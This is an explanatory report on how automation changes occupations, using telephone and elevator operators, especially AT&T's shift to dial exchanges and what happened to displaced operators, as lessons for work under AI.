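# From Operator to Supervisor: What Telephone Operators, Elevator Operators and Similar Occupations Suggest About Work Under AI

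## How automation changes an occupation

Automation transfers work from people to machines, usually one task at a time. Sometimes the machine takes over the main task, the one the job is named for. Telephone operators connected calls by hand until dial exchanges did it, and elevator operators drove the car with a lever until push buttons replaced it. In both trades, an operator was a worker who ran a machine or system directly. Once the machine runs itself, that worker may become its supervisor or leave the occupation. Programmers, translators and office workers now face the same uncertainty with AI.

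### Tasks, occupations and supervisors

A task is one piece of work, such as connecting a call. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that employers hire one kind of worker to do. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) argues that some of the confusion about automation comes from failing to distinguish the two. Bessen followed the 271 detailed occupations of the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, the elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because customers stopped wanting boardinghouses, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. Many occupations were automated over those sixty years, but almost always only in part, with machines taking over some tasks and workers still doing the rest.

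Residual work is the tasks left to people after the main one has been automated. Whether these tasks still make up a job depends on how hard the original tasks were to separate. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets price jobs, not tasks. In their model, an employer can separate the tasks in a weak bundle at little cost, so AI takes some of them and the job narrows to the rest. In a strong bundle, an employer cannot reassign the tasks separately, so AI makes the worker better at the job but does not replace them. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, the outcome depends partly on the machine. A machine with standardised interfaces tends to split a job, while one that runs well only with the worker's knowledge of the context can widen it. Both results are theoretical, and *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026)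 notes that direct evidence on how AI regroups tasks in real projects is still limited.

If the person stays to look after the machine, the work becomes what the engineer Thomas Sheridan called supervisory control. Under the strict definition in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it occasionally and receives information from it, while the computer controls the process through its own sensors and actuators. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result.

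The definition covers a very wide range of skill, from working in the control room of a nuclear power plant to pressing "door open" to stop an elevator's automatic doors when the operator sees a passenger coming.

Sheridan and Hennessy took the term from the way managers give staff general directions and get back summaries. The analogy does not hold for employment. A span of control is the number of employees who report to one manager, while a supervision ratio is the number of machines, vehicles or AI agents that one person oversees. When a span of control widens from five to ten, the ten employees are still on the payroll, but when a supervision ratio rises from five to ten, half of the supervisors' jobs disappear unless the number of machines doubles.

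### Four outcomes

In the best case for the worker, the operator's job becomes a supervisory role that lasts as long as the system is in use. The supervisor sets the system's goals, watches it and steps in when needed. The machine's limits or the law can keep a person in that role. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which models work as a mix of doing things and judging them, notes that a task AI can do may still require human judgment. The paper assumes that some human input will remain because nobody can fully hand over certification, liability and the ownership of a judgment. That assumption is plausible for a surgeon or an auditor, but a legislature or an insurer could stop requiring a person.

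A second possibility is that the job shrinks to handling exceptions, the cases that the automatic system cannot complete and passes to a person. The worker then sees only these cases, which tend to be the difficult ones, instead of the whole flow of work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) restates what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the "ironies of automation", that people keep the hardest tasks but lose the skills those tasks need through lack of practice.

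Self-service moves the task to the customer, as when callers dial or passengers press the button. Bessen does not count this as automation. An airline kiosk shifts work from the ticket agent to the traveller, and total labour may increase. Dialling is partly self-service and partly automation, because the caller supplies the number and the exchange makes the connection. The effect on the agent or operator is much the same in either case, because the paid task is gone.

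The last outcome is disappearance, as happened to elevator operators. Their case contradicts Sheridan, who wrote in *Automation*, a short undated essay, that automation "has not replaced people and never will" and expected the person usually to end up as supervisor. How often whole occupations vanish depends partly on which source is used. According to a March 2026 post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, the United States had 350,000 switchboard operators in 1950 and "the job just went away". Bessen describes the same occupation as shrinking while the number of receptionists grew.

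An occupation can go through several of these changes in turn. An employer may keep operators on to watch a new machine, limit them to handling exceptions once it proves reliable, and later redesign the service so that customers handle most exceptions themselves. A supervisory role in the first few years after automation is therefore weak evidence that the role will last.

### How many people the exceptions employ

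A hypothetical telephone exchange illustrates what determines the number of jobs. The exchange handles 10,000 calls an hour, and each takes an operator 30 seconds. That is 5,000 minutes of work an hour, enough for about 83 operators with no idle time. The company then installs automatic switching, which completes 95% of the calls. The other 5% are exceptions that take an operator 3 minutes each.

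| Stage | Calls per hour | Calls needing an operator | Minutes for each | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual exchange | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 83 |
| Automatic, 5% exceptions | 10,000 | 500 | 3 | 25 |
| Calls triple | 30,000 | 1,500 | 3 | 75 |
| Exceptions fall to 1% | 30,000 | 300 | 3 | 15 |

Automating 95% of calls removes only 70% of the operators' work, because each remaining call takes six times as long as an ordinary call did. When traffic triples, most of the lost jobs return. A better machine then eliminates them again, even though traffic is still three times its original level.

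The general rule follows from setting the old workload equal to the new one. Let *Q* be the number of cases per hour before automation and *t* the minutes that each one took, so that the old workload is *Qt*. Let *e* be the share of cases that become exceptions, *t_e* the minutes per exception, and *g* the factor by which demand multiplies. The new workload is *gQ* × *e* × *t_e*. Employment holds only if this is at least *Qt*, which means

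*g* ≥ *t* / (*e* × *t_e*).

With 5% exceptions, the threshold is 0.5 / (0.05 × 3), so traffic has to grow to more than about 3.3 times its old level before the exchange needs more operators than it started with. With 1% exceptions, the threshold is nearly 17. With no exceptions, it is infinite, and no growth in demand can preserve the job. This is why Bessen stresses the difference between mostly and completely automated occupations.

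The two quantities in the denominator may be linked, because engineers are likely to remove the easy exceptions first, leaving those that take longer. If the 1% took 6 minutes each, the exchange in the last row would need 30 operators instead of 15. The rule also omits repair staff, spare operators for busy minutes, and anyone who watches the machine while nothing is wrong. The number of watchers depends on the supervision ratio and hardly at all on the exceptions.

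### Demand, displacement and new work

Displacement is economists' term for the loss of workers' tasks to a machine. Whether it reduces the number of jobs depends on how buyers respond when the product gets cheaper. In its general form, the staffing rule is that employment equals demand divided by output per worker (Bessen 2019, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*). In the invented exchange, output rises from 120 calls per operator-hour to 400, a factor of 3.3, so demand has to rise by the same factor to keep employment from falling. If competition passes the whole saving on to customers, this requires a price elasticity of demand of at least 1, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by at least 1%. In practice, the automatic equipment also costs money, so the price falls proportionally less than the labour per call, and demand has to be even more responsive.

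Cotton is Bessen's strongest example. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies roughly three times as much labour. Machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose. Employment later fell, and the broadwoven textile industry went from more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Trade accounts for part of the fall, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the long decline to technology and satisfied demand. People had many unmet uses for cloth when it was expensive, but once it was cheap, further price cuts increased sales only slightly, so productivity gains reduced the number of jobs.

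*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) finds a similar dependence in a simulated labour market with AI workers. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. At 4 and 8, it rises by 0.7 and 0.3 points, although AI ends up doing about a third of the work in both cases. Even the lowest of these elasticities is above Bessen's break-even point of 1, so that threshold does not carry over to this simulation. In the low-elasticity runs, about 22 jobs are lost per run, 13 through reduced hiring and fewer than 9 through layoffs. Firms dismiss about 22 workers per run, but most of them find another job, so each dismissal does not add one job to the total loss. When firms hire less, part of the loss can fall on people looking for work, not only on incumbents, the people already in an occupation when automation arrives.

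Employment can also recover through new work, meaning tasks or jobs that did not exist before. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimate that most Americans now work in job specialties introduced after 1940. To find which inventions produce such specialties, they compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of the tasks workers perform and of what occupations produce. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled workers' tasks, as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, and as both if it resembled both. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counted as automation for mail handlers, and a patent on solar power conversion counted as augmentation for solar electricians.

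Augmentation led to new job titles and growth in the occupation, while automation reduced employment and led to no new titles. To test whether these effects were causal, Autor and colleagues traced the patents back to breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the results held. Occupations with a lot of automation also tend to have a lot of augmentation, so an operator's trade may well gain new specialties. On this evidence, though, those specialties come from inventions other than the one that automated the main task.

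New work also does not go mainly to the people who lost the old work. The Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), a summary of later research by the same four economists, reports that 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. Workers under 30 were the most likely to hold these jobs, and those aged 55 to 64 were the least likely. The jobs pay more than comparable older ones, but the premium shrinks as more people learn the skill. Former operators can end up worse off even if the economy adds a new job for every operator job lost.

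### Measuring titles, skill, pay and employment

The evidence on job titles comes largely from what people write on census forms. Census Bureau coders sort the answers using an index of about 30,000 occupation titles, grouped into several hundred codes. Autor and colleagues dated new work by comparing successive editions of this index, which is slow to add new occupations. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910, but airplane designer did not enter the index until 1950. A title can also stay in use after the work it described has changed, so its survival is poor evidence that the job has stayed the same.

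Skill is harder to observe. One source is the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US Labor Department catalogue of what workers in each job do. Autor and colleagues used its 1939 and 1977 editions. Another is schooling. Bessen found that the share of workers with four years of college rose in occupations that used computers more. But schooling describes the people employers hire, and employers may ask for degrees simply because graduates are plentiful. Bessen doubts that explanation because wages rose along with the college share. Researchers usually rely on such measures to judge whether a job has been upgraded or deskilled, meaning that it requires more or less skill after its tools change.

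Pay figures come mostly from household surveys. Average pay can mislead when an occupation is shrinking, because if junior operators leave first, the average rises even if nobody gets a raise. Employment figures depend on whether the researcher counts workers or hours. Bessen sometimes divides total hours by 2,080, the number of hours in a full-time year, so that two half-time workers count as one.

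Comparisons over many decades are also difficult because every US census of the twentieth century classified occupations differently. The census counted cashiers as clerical workers in 1950 and as sales workers in 2000. When an occupation becomes very small, statisticians merge it into a larger one, which makes the last years of a disappearing occupation the hardest to track. To count the occupations that had vanished, Bessen had to trace the 1950 titles that later censuses had renamed or merged.

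Even the standard historical series include many estimates. The Census Bureau's *Occupational Trends in the United States 1900 to 1950* adjusts older figures to the 1950 definitions and fills gaps with new estimates. The 1910 census counted too many farm workers and the 1920 census too few, and researchers disagreed considerably about the size of the correction. The Bureau kept its earlier adjustments because it had no convincing evidence that any other set was better. Errors of this kind could not explain a fall from hundreds of thousands of workers to almost none, but a change of a few per cent between two censuses may only reflect a change in the categories.

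## Telephone exchanges and the dial, 1878–1940

When the first telephone exchanges opened in 1878, teenage boys worked the switchboards. The boys were rude and immature, according to Historic New England's *Women in the Workplace* (2023), and companies began hiring women instead, starting with Emma Nutt in September 1878. By 1920, operators made up 65% of American telephone workers, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's study of AT&T, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021; published in *Management Science* in 2024). Almost all of them were young, white, American-born women. Their main task was call switching, which meant connecting the caller's line to the recipient's.

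### A manual call

The US Bureau of Standards circular *Telephone Service* (1921) describes how operators connected calls. When a caller lifted the receiver, a small lamp lit up in front of an "A" operator, the one who answered subscribers. She typically had 17 pairs of cords, each cord ending in a plug. She put one plug of a pair into the caller's socket, or jack, pressed a key to connect her own telephone and asked for the number. If she could reach the jack of the line the caller wanted, she tapped its rim with the other plug. A click in her receiver meant the line was busy. If she heard nothing, she pushed the plug in and rang the bell at the other end. One lamp went out when the person answered. When both people had hung up, two lamps lit up and she pulled out the plugs. For subscribers who paid by the call, she also pressed a key that advanced a meter, or wrote a ticket.

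An operator could reach only a limited number of jacks. *Need of a Telephone Workers Industrial Union* (R. B., 1920), a telephone worker's angry account in a union magazine, put the limit at 8,000 or 9,000 numbers at full stretch. A call to a line in another exchange needed a second operator there, called the "B" operator. The first, or "A", operator pressed a button to speak to her and gave the number. The B operator named a free connecting line, called a trunk, tested the line the caller wanted and plugged the trunk into it, while the A operator plugged the caller into the near end. In big cities the call might pass through a third, "tandem" operator on the way.

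### The same call by dial

In a dial exchange with 10,000 lines, a caller who wanted number 2462 lifted the receiver, and a switch on the caller's line found a free path to a machine called a selector. The caller dialled 2. As the dial turned back to rest, it interrupted the current on the line twice, and each interruption raised a set of metal contacts in the selector by one level. At the second level, the selector turned by itself until it reached a free path to another selector, which served only the numbers from 2000 to 2999. The digit 4 took the call on to the 2400s in the same way. The last machine, the connector, used both remaining digits, rising six levels for the 6 and turning two steps for the 2 until its contacts touched the line of number 2462. If that line was busy, the connector sent the caller a buzzing sound. Otherwise it rang the bell, and when both people hung up, the switches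 released the lines.

| Step in a local call | Manual exchange | Dial exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the caller | A operator | Line switch and first selector |
| Find the line wanted | A operator, often with a B operator | Caller dials, selectors and connector follow |
| Test whether it is busy | Operator | Connector |
| Ring the bell | Operator | Connector |
| Disconnect | Operator | Switches |
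| Record a charge | Operator | Meter, or an operator on shared lines |

The caller's share of the work grew only slightly, from speaking the number to dialling it. The exchange equipment took over nearly everything else.

Engineers had also built semiautomatic exchanges, in which operators still took the calls and used automatic switches to help complete them. The equipment passed each call to the first available operator. With the dial, callers could make ordinary local calls without an operator.

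### Skills and ranks in the manual exchange

An average A operator could handle about 230 standard calls an hour, or one every 16 seconds, while meeting the company's target for answering time. The Bureau of Standards defined a standard call as a simple local call that needed no second operator. Other kinds of call counted as more or less than one standard call, so that an exchange could calculate its staffing from expected traffic. B operators did less for each call and handled many more, 800 to 1,000 an hour at peak times, according to a 1947 government report that Feigenbaum and Gross cite.

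Operators had to understand callers who spoke indistinctly, know which trunks led where, use set phrases to keep conversations short, and answer a neighbour's calls when they had none of their own. Companies screened applicants for hearing, eyesight, schooling and general appearance. In large cities, recruits then spent about three weeks at a company school with a practice switchboard, after which they could handle a light load. The average operator there might leave after only a year, so companies trained replacements constantly. Judged by its training time, the job was not highly skilled, though operators became faster and more accurate with experience.

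In AT&T's 1917 job classification, students and junior operators were in training. Above them were operators, then supervisors, then the chief operator, who was in charge of the whole operating staff. An exchange supervisor managed people rather than an automatic system. R. B. describes her pacing behind a row of about 12 operators, keeping discipline, placing operators where they worked best and giving instructions. She also took over any call that needed an unusual amount of work, so it would not hold up the rest. The manual exchange thus already separated difficult calls from routine ones and gave them to a more experienced woman.

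Service observers listened in on a sample of calls without the operators' knowledge and timed each step. Dial equipment made much of this unnecessary, because the machines always worked at nearly the same speed. Alarm signals alerted attendants when a switch failed.

### Why AT&T waited

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first automatic switching system in 1889, supposedly because the local operator, a competitor's wife, was diverting his calls. AT&T did not open its first dial exchange, in Norfolk, Virginia, until November 1919. It converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

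AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The equipment could not match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to install it in large cities with several exchanges, where AT&T's engineers expected the equipment to cut the need for operators by 70–80%.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the bigger obstacle was how much of the company depended on the operator. She timed calls and wrote the tickets the company used for billing. She also helped callers who did not know a number and dealt with emergencies and bad connections. Telephones, directories and buildings were designed for a system with operators.

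Telephone numbers also had to change. In a city with several exchanges, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but they couldn't dial a name with digits alone. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. It also had to replace the telephones, print new directories and use films, newspapers and demonstrations to teach people to dial. Some customers resented having to dial calls themselves. Dial service also replaced wages with equipment costs, which required new accounting and often new prices, which a regulator had to approve.

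In the study's small model of this problem, a company carries out several activities, such as billing and maintaining telephones, that all interact with switching. Each activity initially costs 1. Automating switching lowers that cost by ½α, and automating the activity itself lowers it by another ½α. The cost is also lower by β if switching and the activity are both manual or both automatic.

With invented values of α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, an entirely manual company pays 0.85 per activity. If it automates only the switching, it pays 0.90, because it saves 0.10 on the work but loses the 0.15 it saved by using matching methods. If it automates everything, it pays 0.65. Whenever β is larger than ½α, automating the switching alone costs more than staying manual. Automating everything costs less per activity, but the company must buy new equipment for every activity, and it recovers that cost only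 if the equipment is good enough and the market large enough. Feigenbaum and Gross use company records to show that these dependencies existed, but they do not measure β, so the model illustrates their explanation without testing it.

Feigenbaum and Gross reject another possible explanation, that the operator's own tasks were hard to separate, because AT&T passed call monitoring and ticket writing to other workers once dial arrived. In Garicano, Li and Wu's terms, the operator's job was a weak bundle. The difficulty of rearranging everything around the job protected it for thirty years, until AT&T had worked out a standard procedure that it could repeat in city after city.

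### Why large cities came first

After AT&T had a working system, it took almost sixty years to install it everywhere. The Depression and wartime limits on copper explain only part of the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of it to the number of possible connections. With *Q* subscribers, there are *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible pairs of callers. A thousand subscribers make about half a million pairs, ten thousand about 50 million, and 45,000 more than a billion.

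In their model, the cost of manual service depends on the number of possible pairs of subscribers. If each pair costs *c*, adding one subscriber to the existing *Q* raises the cost by *cQ*, and the total is roughly ½*cQ*². A dial system that lowers the cost per pair to *c′* saves ½(*c* − *c′*)*Q*². A city with ten times as many subscribers as a town therefore saves about a hundred times as much, so dial can be worth installing there even if the equipment costs ten times as much.

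The squared term probably exaggerates the effect, because operators handle actual calls and most pairs of subscribers never speak to each other. According to the study's industry figures, telephone companies employed 15.5 people per million calls in 1902 and 12.0 in 1917, when AT&T still had no dial exchanges. The number of telephones grew fivefold over the same period. These averages combine villages with cities and reflect improvements in manual equipment, so costs could still have been rising in the largest cities, where a single call might take two or three operators.

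Larger cities tended to convert first, which fits the general argument. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of cities ranked 51 to 100, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Santa Catalina Island, the last to convert, had about 2,000 residents. But some independent companies had installed Strowger's system early in rural exchanges, where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock.

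AT&T also complained that it could not find enough suitable operators. An internal memorandum of 1930 warned that, if growth continued, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities. AT&T caused part of the shortage itself by hiring from such a narrow group. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women already had jobs did not convert to dial earlier, which suggests that a general shortage of workers was not the main reason AT&T adopted it.

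A post on the blog Conversable Economist raises the question of whether AT&T would have automated faster if it had not been a monopoly. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that monopoly explains the delay. They note that regulators set prices that limited AT&T's return on its capital, so buying equipment gave the company grounds to ask for higher prices. They also point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows what competition would have done. The independents' early use of automatic switching suggests that competition might have brought at least some conversions forward.

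### What happened to the workforce

To measure the effect of dial, Feigenbaum and Gross needed to know when each city converted. AT&T had no complete list because its regional companies made the decisions, so the researchers and their assistants reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of cutovers from manual operation to dial. They combined these dates with an AT&T list of large cities and the full US censuses of 1910, 1920, 1930 and 1940.

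The main analysis covers 2,846 cities that had at most 100,000 people in 1920. Of these, 261 converted to dial before the 1940 census. Cities of this size usually converted all at once, often at midnight on a Saturday, when technicians cut the wires to the switchboard and connected the new machines. Big cities converted one exchange at a time over many years, which would have made any comparison less clear.

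The method compares changes in telephone employment in cities that converted to dial with changes over the same years in cities that had not. It adjusts for lasting differences between cities, trends within each state, and different trends in larger and smaller cities. If employment in the converting cities would otherwise have changed as it did in the others, the remaining difference is the effect of dial.

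Feigenbaum and Gross describe falls of nearly 50% in the number of operators and 30% in all telephone employment. Their estimates are changes in natural logarithms, −0.443 and −0.262, which convert to falls of about 36% and 23%. The last column of the table below uses the same conversion. The other columns give each occupation's share of telephone workers in cities across the country and the proportion of its workers who were women.

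| Occupation | Share in 1920 | Share in 1940 | Women | Change after cutover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 65.4% | 55.4% | 95% | −36% |
| Linemen and servicemen | 10.5% | 19.0% | 1% | No clear change |
| Clerks | 6.4% | 6.9% | 57% | +11% (women) |
| Electricians | 3.0% | 0.2% | Under 1% | −10% |
| Managers | 1.9% | 2.6% | 24% | +9% |
| Electrical engineers | 0.8% | 3.0% | 1% | +14% |
| Inspectors | 0.8% | 0.5% | 18% | +5% |

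The number of mechanics also rose, by about 7%. These gains were small in absolute numbers. Operators outnumbered engineers by about 80 to 1 in 1920, so a 14% rise in engineers could not offset a 36% fall in operators. Linemen nearly doubled their share of the workforce, but the cutovers do not explain this, because the number of linemen did not clearly change in cities that converted compared with cities that had not.

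Electricians became less common while electrical engineers became more common. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as demand for people who could set up whole electromechanical systems as well as repair equipment. They find the same shift in the job titles that workers gave to the census. Some of the shift may be the same kind of worker reporting a grander title, and census answers alone cannot rule this out.

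Cutovers also created temporary work. In the months before a cutover, an exchange needed operators for positions that would disappear once the machines were connected.

### The operators who stayed

Even the smaller figure for the fall in operators is large, but it is well below the 70–80% that AT&T's engineers had forecast. One reason is that dial at first handled mainly local calls. A long-distance call still needed one operator to write down the details, and usually another to connect it from city to city and time the conversation. Callers typically reached these operators by dialling 0. Operators also gave out numbers, handled emergencies and helped when a call failed. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an entry in an engineering history wiki, also lists collect calls, for which the person called agrees to pay.

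Only some of the work left to operators involved exceptions in the strict sense, such as when a caller dialled a disconnected number and the automatic system could not complete the call. Long-distance calls were a whole class of traffic that the local machines did not yet handle, and operators kept that work only until engineers automated it too.

After a cutover, the average age of operators rose by about a year and a half, as the number aged 16 to 25 fell by about 41% and the number aged 26 and over fell by 28%. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that the remaining calls were more complex and needed more mature or experienced women. That is plausible, since long-distance calls involved more steps than local ones. But the average age would also rise if exchanges stopped hiring 16-year-olds or dismissed the newest operators first, so this is only indirect evidence that the work became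 more skilled.

### Who supervised the machines

Managers became slightly more numerous while the workforce shrank, so the span of control fell by an estimated 13 or so workers per manager, in a sample where the average was 22. The size of that drop is uncertain, because a 23% cut in workers and a 9% rise in managers would lower a ratio of 22 only to about 16. Exchanges with unusually many workers per manager may have influenced the estimate. The ratio may also leave out much of the hierarchy on the operating floor, because AT&T classified supervisors and chief operators as experienced switchboard operators. If they described their jobs similarly to the census, they would be counted as operators rather than managers.

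Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the fall in managers' span of control to the kind of work that disappeared. One supervisor could oversee a whole row of operators doing the same thing, and one chief operator could manage the entire staff. Without those operators, each manager had fewer people. Earlier research on information technology had found the opposite, that computers let managers oversee more people. The telephone managers still supervised people, so their narrower span of control did not mean that they had become supervisors of machines.

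The technicians who responded to alarms and tested and repaired switches had the role closest to a supervisor's in Sheridan's sense. Their jobs grew in number, but they were in a different department from the operators'. Operators belonged to the Traffic department, which ran the switchboards, while the Plant department installed and maintained the equipment. Handling 230 calls an hour did little to prepare an operator to repair a selector. AT&T's 1917 classification also reserved the technicians' work for men by name, calling them "Central Office Installation and Maintenance Men", and about 99% of the industry's electricians and electrical engineers were men.

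Among the telephone industry's growing occupations, clerical work was the main one that employed many women. It took over some of the operators' record-keeping, but it offered far too few jobs for all the operators who lost theirs. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) traced individual women and found that operators from cities that had converted to dial were less likely to be working at all ten years later.

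## What happened to the telephone operators, 1920 to today

Operators in cities that converted to dial were worse off ten years later than operators elsewhere, but the young women who reached working age after them, including those who would otherwise have become operators, found jobs at about the same rate as before. Feigenbaum and Gross, whose first study counted jobs in the telephone industry, reported both findings in a second study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024.

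In 1920 about 2% of all working women in the United States were telephone operators, as were about 4% of the nearly 3 million young, white, American-born women with jobs. Far more women held the job at some point in their lives, because up to 40% of operators left each year. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940.

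### Following women through family trees

Historians who trace people from one census to the next usually match them by name, birthplace and year of birth. This works for men, but most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross illustrate the problem with Daisy Fay of *The Great Gatsby*, born in Kentucky in 1902, who marries Tom Buchanan in 1922. A search of the 1930 census for Daisy Fay would miss her, and might find a different Daisy who had married a Mr Fay.

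Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a public genealogy website where people build family trees, usually of their own ancestors, and attach historical records to them. Someone who knows a grandmother's maiden and married names may already have attached both of her census entries. They began with 96,183 telephone-company operators in the 1920 census and 61,110 in the 1930 census, all in the same smaller cities as their first study. They found just over a third of these women in the family trees, and about half of those had a link to the next census. That left 16,253 operators to follow from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940.

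The linked women are only 17–18% of the operators Feigenbaum and Gross started with, and a woman without descendants is less likely to appear in anyone's family tree. Feigenbaum and Gross gave more weight to the kinds of women who were hard to link, and they found that a cutover did not affect a woman's chance of being linked. Their results were similar when they included only women who had stayed single or had been married all along. But weighting cannot correct for differences that the census did not record.

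They also needed to separate the effect of dial from other changes in a city. For each operator, they looked for other working women in the same census district, an area of roughly 1,000 residents. The women had to be within five years of her age and match her on race, marital status, whether they had children, and whether they and their parents were born in the United States. About three quarters of the operators had at least one match, and the average was 4.7.

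The cutover lowered the chance that operators over 25 would still be telephone-company operators ten years later by an estimated 12 percentage points. In cities that stayed manual, these women were 40.5 points more likely than their matched neighbours to hold that job ten years later. In cities that converted, they were 28.5 points more likely. The estimate is the difference between these two gaps, so a local slump that hurt all working women equally would lower the figures for both groups and leave the estimate unchanged.

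### The women who lost their jobs

The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of a cutover on women who were operators at the start of the decade. Figures in parentheses are too imprecise to distinguish from zero at the usual 5% level.

| Ten years later | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the telephone industry | −8.1 | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
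| Other job in the telephone industry | +1.0 | +1.4 | (+0.4) | (+2.3) |
| Operator in another industry | (+0.3) | (+0.5) | (+1.2) | (+0.5) |
| Working at all | −3.6 | (−2.8) | (−3.2) | −7.5 |

Even in cities that stayed manual, only about a quarter of operators were still in the job after ten years. An 8-point drop from that level means that the cutover to machines, which took over most local calls, removed roughly a third of the operators who would have stayed.

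Very few of the displaced women moved to another job in the telephone industry. Operating private switchboards in offices and hotels required almost the same skills, but not many of the women moved into that work either.

Women over 25 fared worst. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job, which accounts for more than half of the fall in their chance of still being operators. Marriage explains little of this. Single women over 25 may have become somewhat more likely to marry after a cutover, but the estimate is weak, and younger women's marriage rates did not clearly change. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that operating was one of the few jobs in which a woman could make a career. Women who had stayed past 25 were the most likely to have planned on a career, and they had spent years learning skills that few other employers needed.

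Among operators still working ten years later, those from converted cities were about 11 percentage points less likely to be in the same occupation and industry, and about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. The census did not ask about wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each occupation the median earnings of the women who held it that year. This measure misses any woman who took a pay cut without changing occupation.

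Feigenbaum and Gross's estimates imply that operators in converted cities ended up with occupational earnings about 5% lower than those of operators in manual cities. Their paper describes earnings as falling by 5% in converted cities and rising by 8% elsewhere, which would put the two groups about 13% apart. However, the 8% is the advantage that operators in manual cities had over their matched neighbours, and a cutover reduced that advantage by 5 percentage points.

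Operators over 20 were also more likely to leave their city after a cutover, although the effect was small and the estimates were imprecise.

A 1933 report by Ethel Best for the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's summary. A year after losing their positions, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some of them in other cities. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, including 10 in shops, 8 in offices, 7 at private switchboards, 4 in factories, and others as waitresses, nurses or beauticians. The remaining 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and then earned less than before. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them work.

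In this survey, 25 of the 78 women were back at the telephone company or operating a private switchboard, far more than one would expect from the census results. But the Women's Bureau recorded where displaced women were after one year, while the census analysis compares the lives of operators who had faced a cutover, up to ten years later, with those of operators who had not. The survey was also small, and the Depression may have affected its results as much as the switch to dial did.

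### The young women who came after them

To study later cohorts, Feigenbaum and Gross compared women aged 16 to 25 in one census with women of the same age in the next, in cities that converted and cities that did not. They report that the number of young operators fell by 50–80% as soon as a city converted, and did not recover. If these figures are again changes in logarithms, the percentage fall was 39–55%, in line with the 41% that their first study implies for this age group. Either way, exchanges that had hired school-leavers every month now hired few of them.

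The share of young women with jobs nevertheless stayed almost the same. Operator jobs fell by 0.66 for every 100 young women in a city, but employment among them rose by 0.03 per 100, which is effectively zero. Young women did not stay in school longer or marry more often. The population of these cities continued to grow, so people moving away does not explain the steady employment rate.

The margin of error on the employment figure is wide, from a fall of about 0.8 per 100 to a rise of about 0.9. A fall as large as the entire loss of operator jobs is just inside that range. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no fall in employment among women aged 26 to 35 or in larger cities, which makes a full recovery more likely but does not prove it.

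The next table shows how each occupation's share of working young women changed after a cutover, in percentage points. Parentheses again mark estimates not clearly different from zero.

| Occupation | Ages 16–25 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 | (+0.49) | +0.55 |
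| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | (+0.12) | (+0.11) |
| Office machine operators | (+0.05) | (+0.03) | (+0.06) |
| Sales clerks | (+0.08) | (+0.18) | (−0.02) |
| Other office clerks | (−0.26) | (−0.21) | (−0.31) |

Jobs in restaurants and secretarial work made up for most of the lost operator jobs. Women in their early twenties often went into secretarial work, which paid about as well as operating. Teenagers were more likely to wait on tables, which paid less than operating. Typical pay in the occupations young women held fell by about 1% overall and by nearly 2% for those aged 16 to 20.

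### Where the other jobs came from

Young women's employment could have held steady because they accepted lower wages. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of this in the 1940 census, but they could use only 72 cities with cutovers, and their estimates do not rule out a 10% change in wages in either direction. They also found no evidence that would-be operators pushed other people out of secretarial or restaurant jobs. The share of those jobs held by young, white, American-born women did not rise after a cutover.

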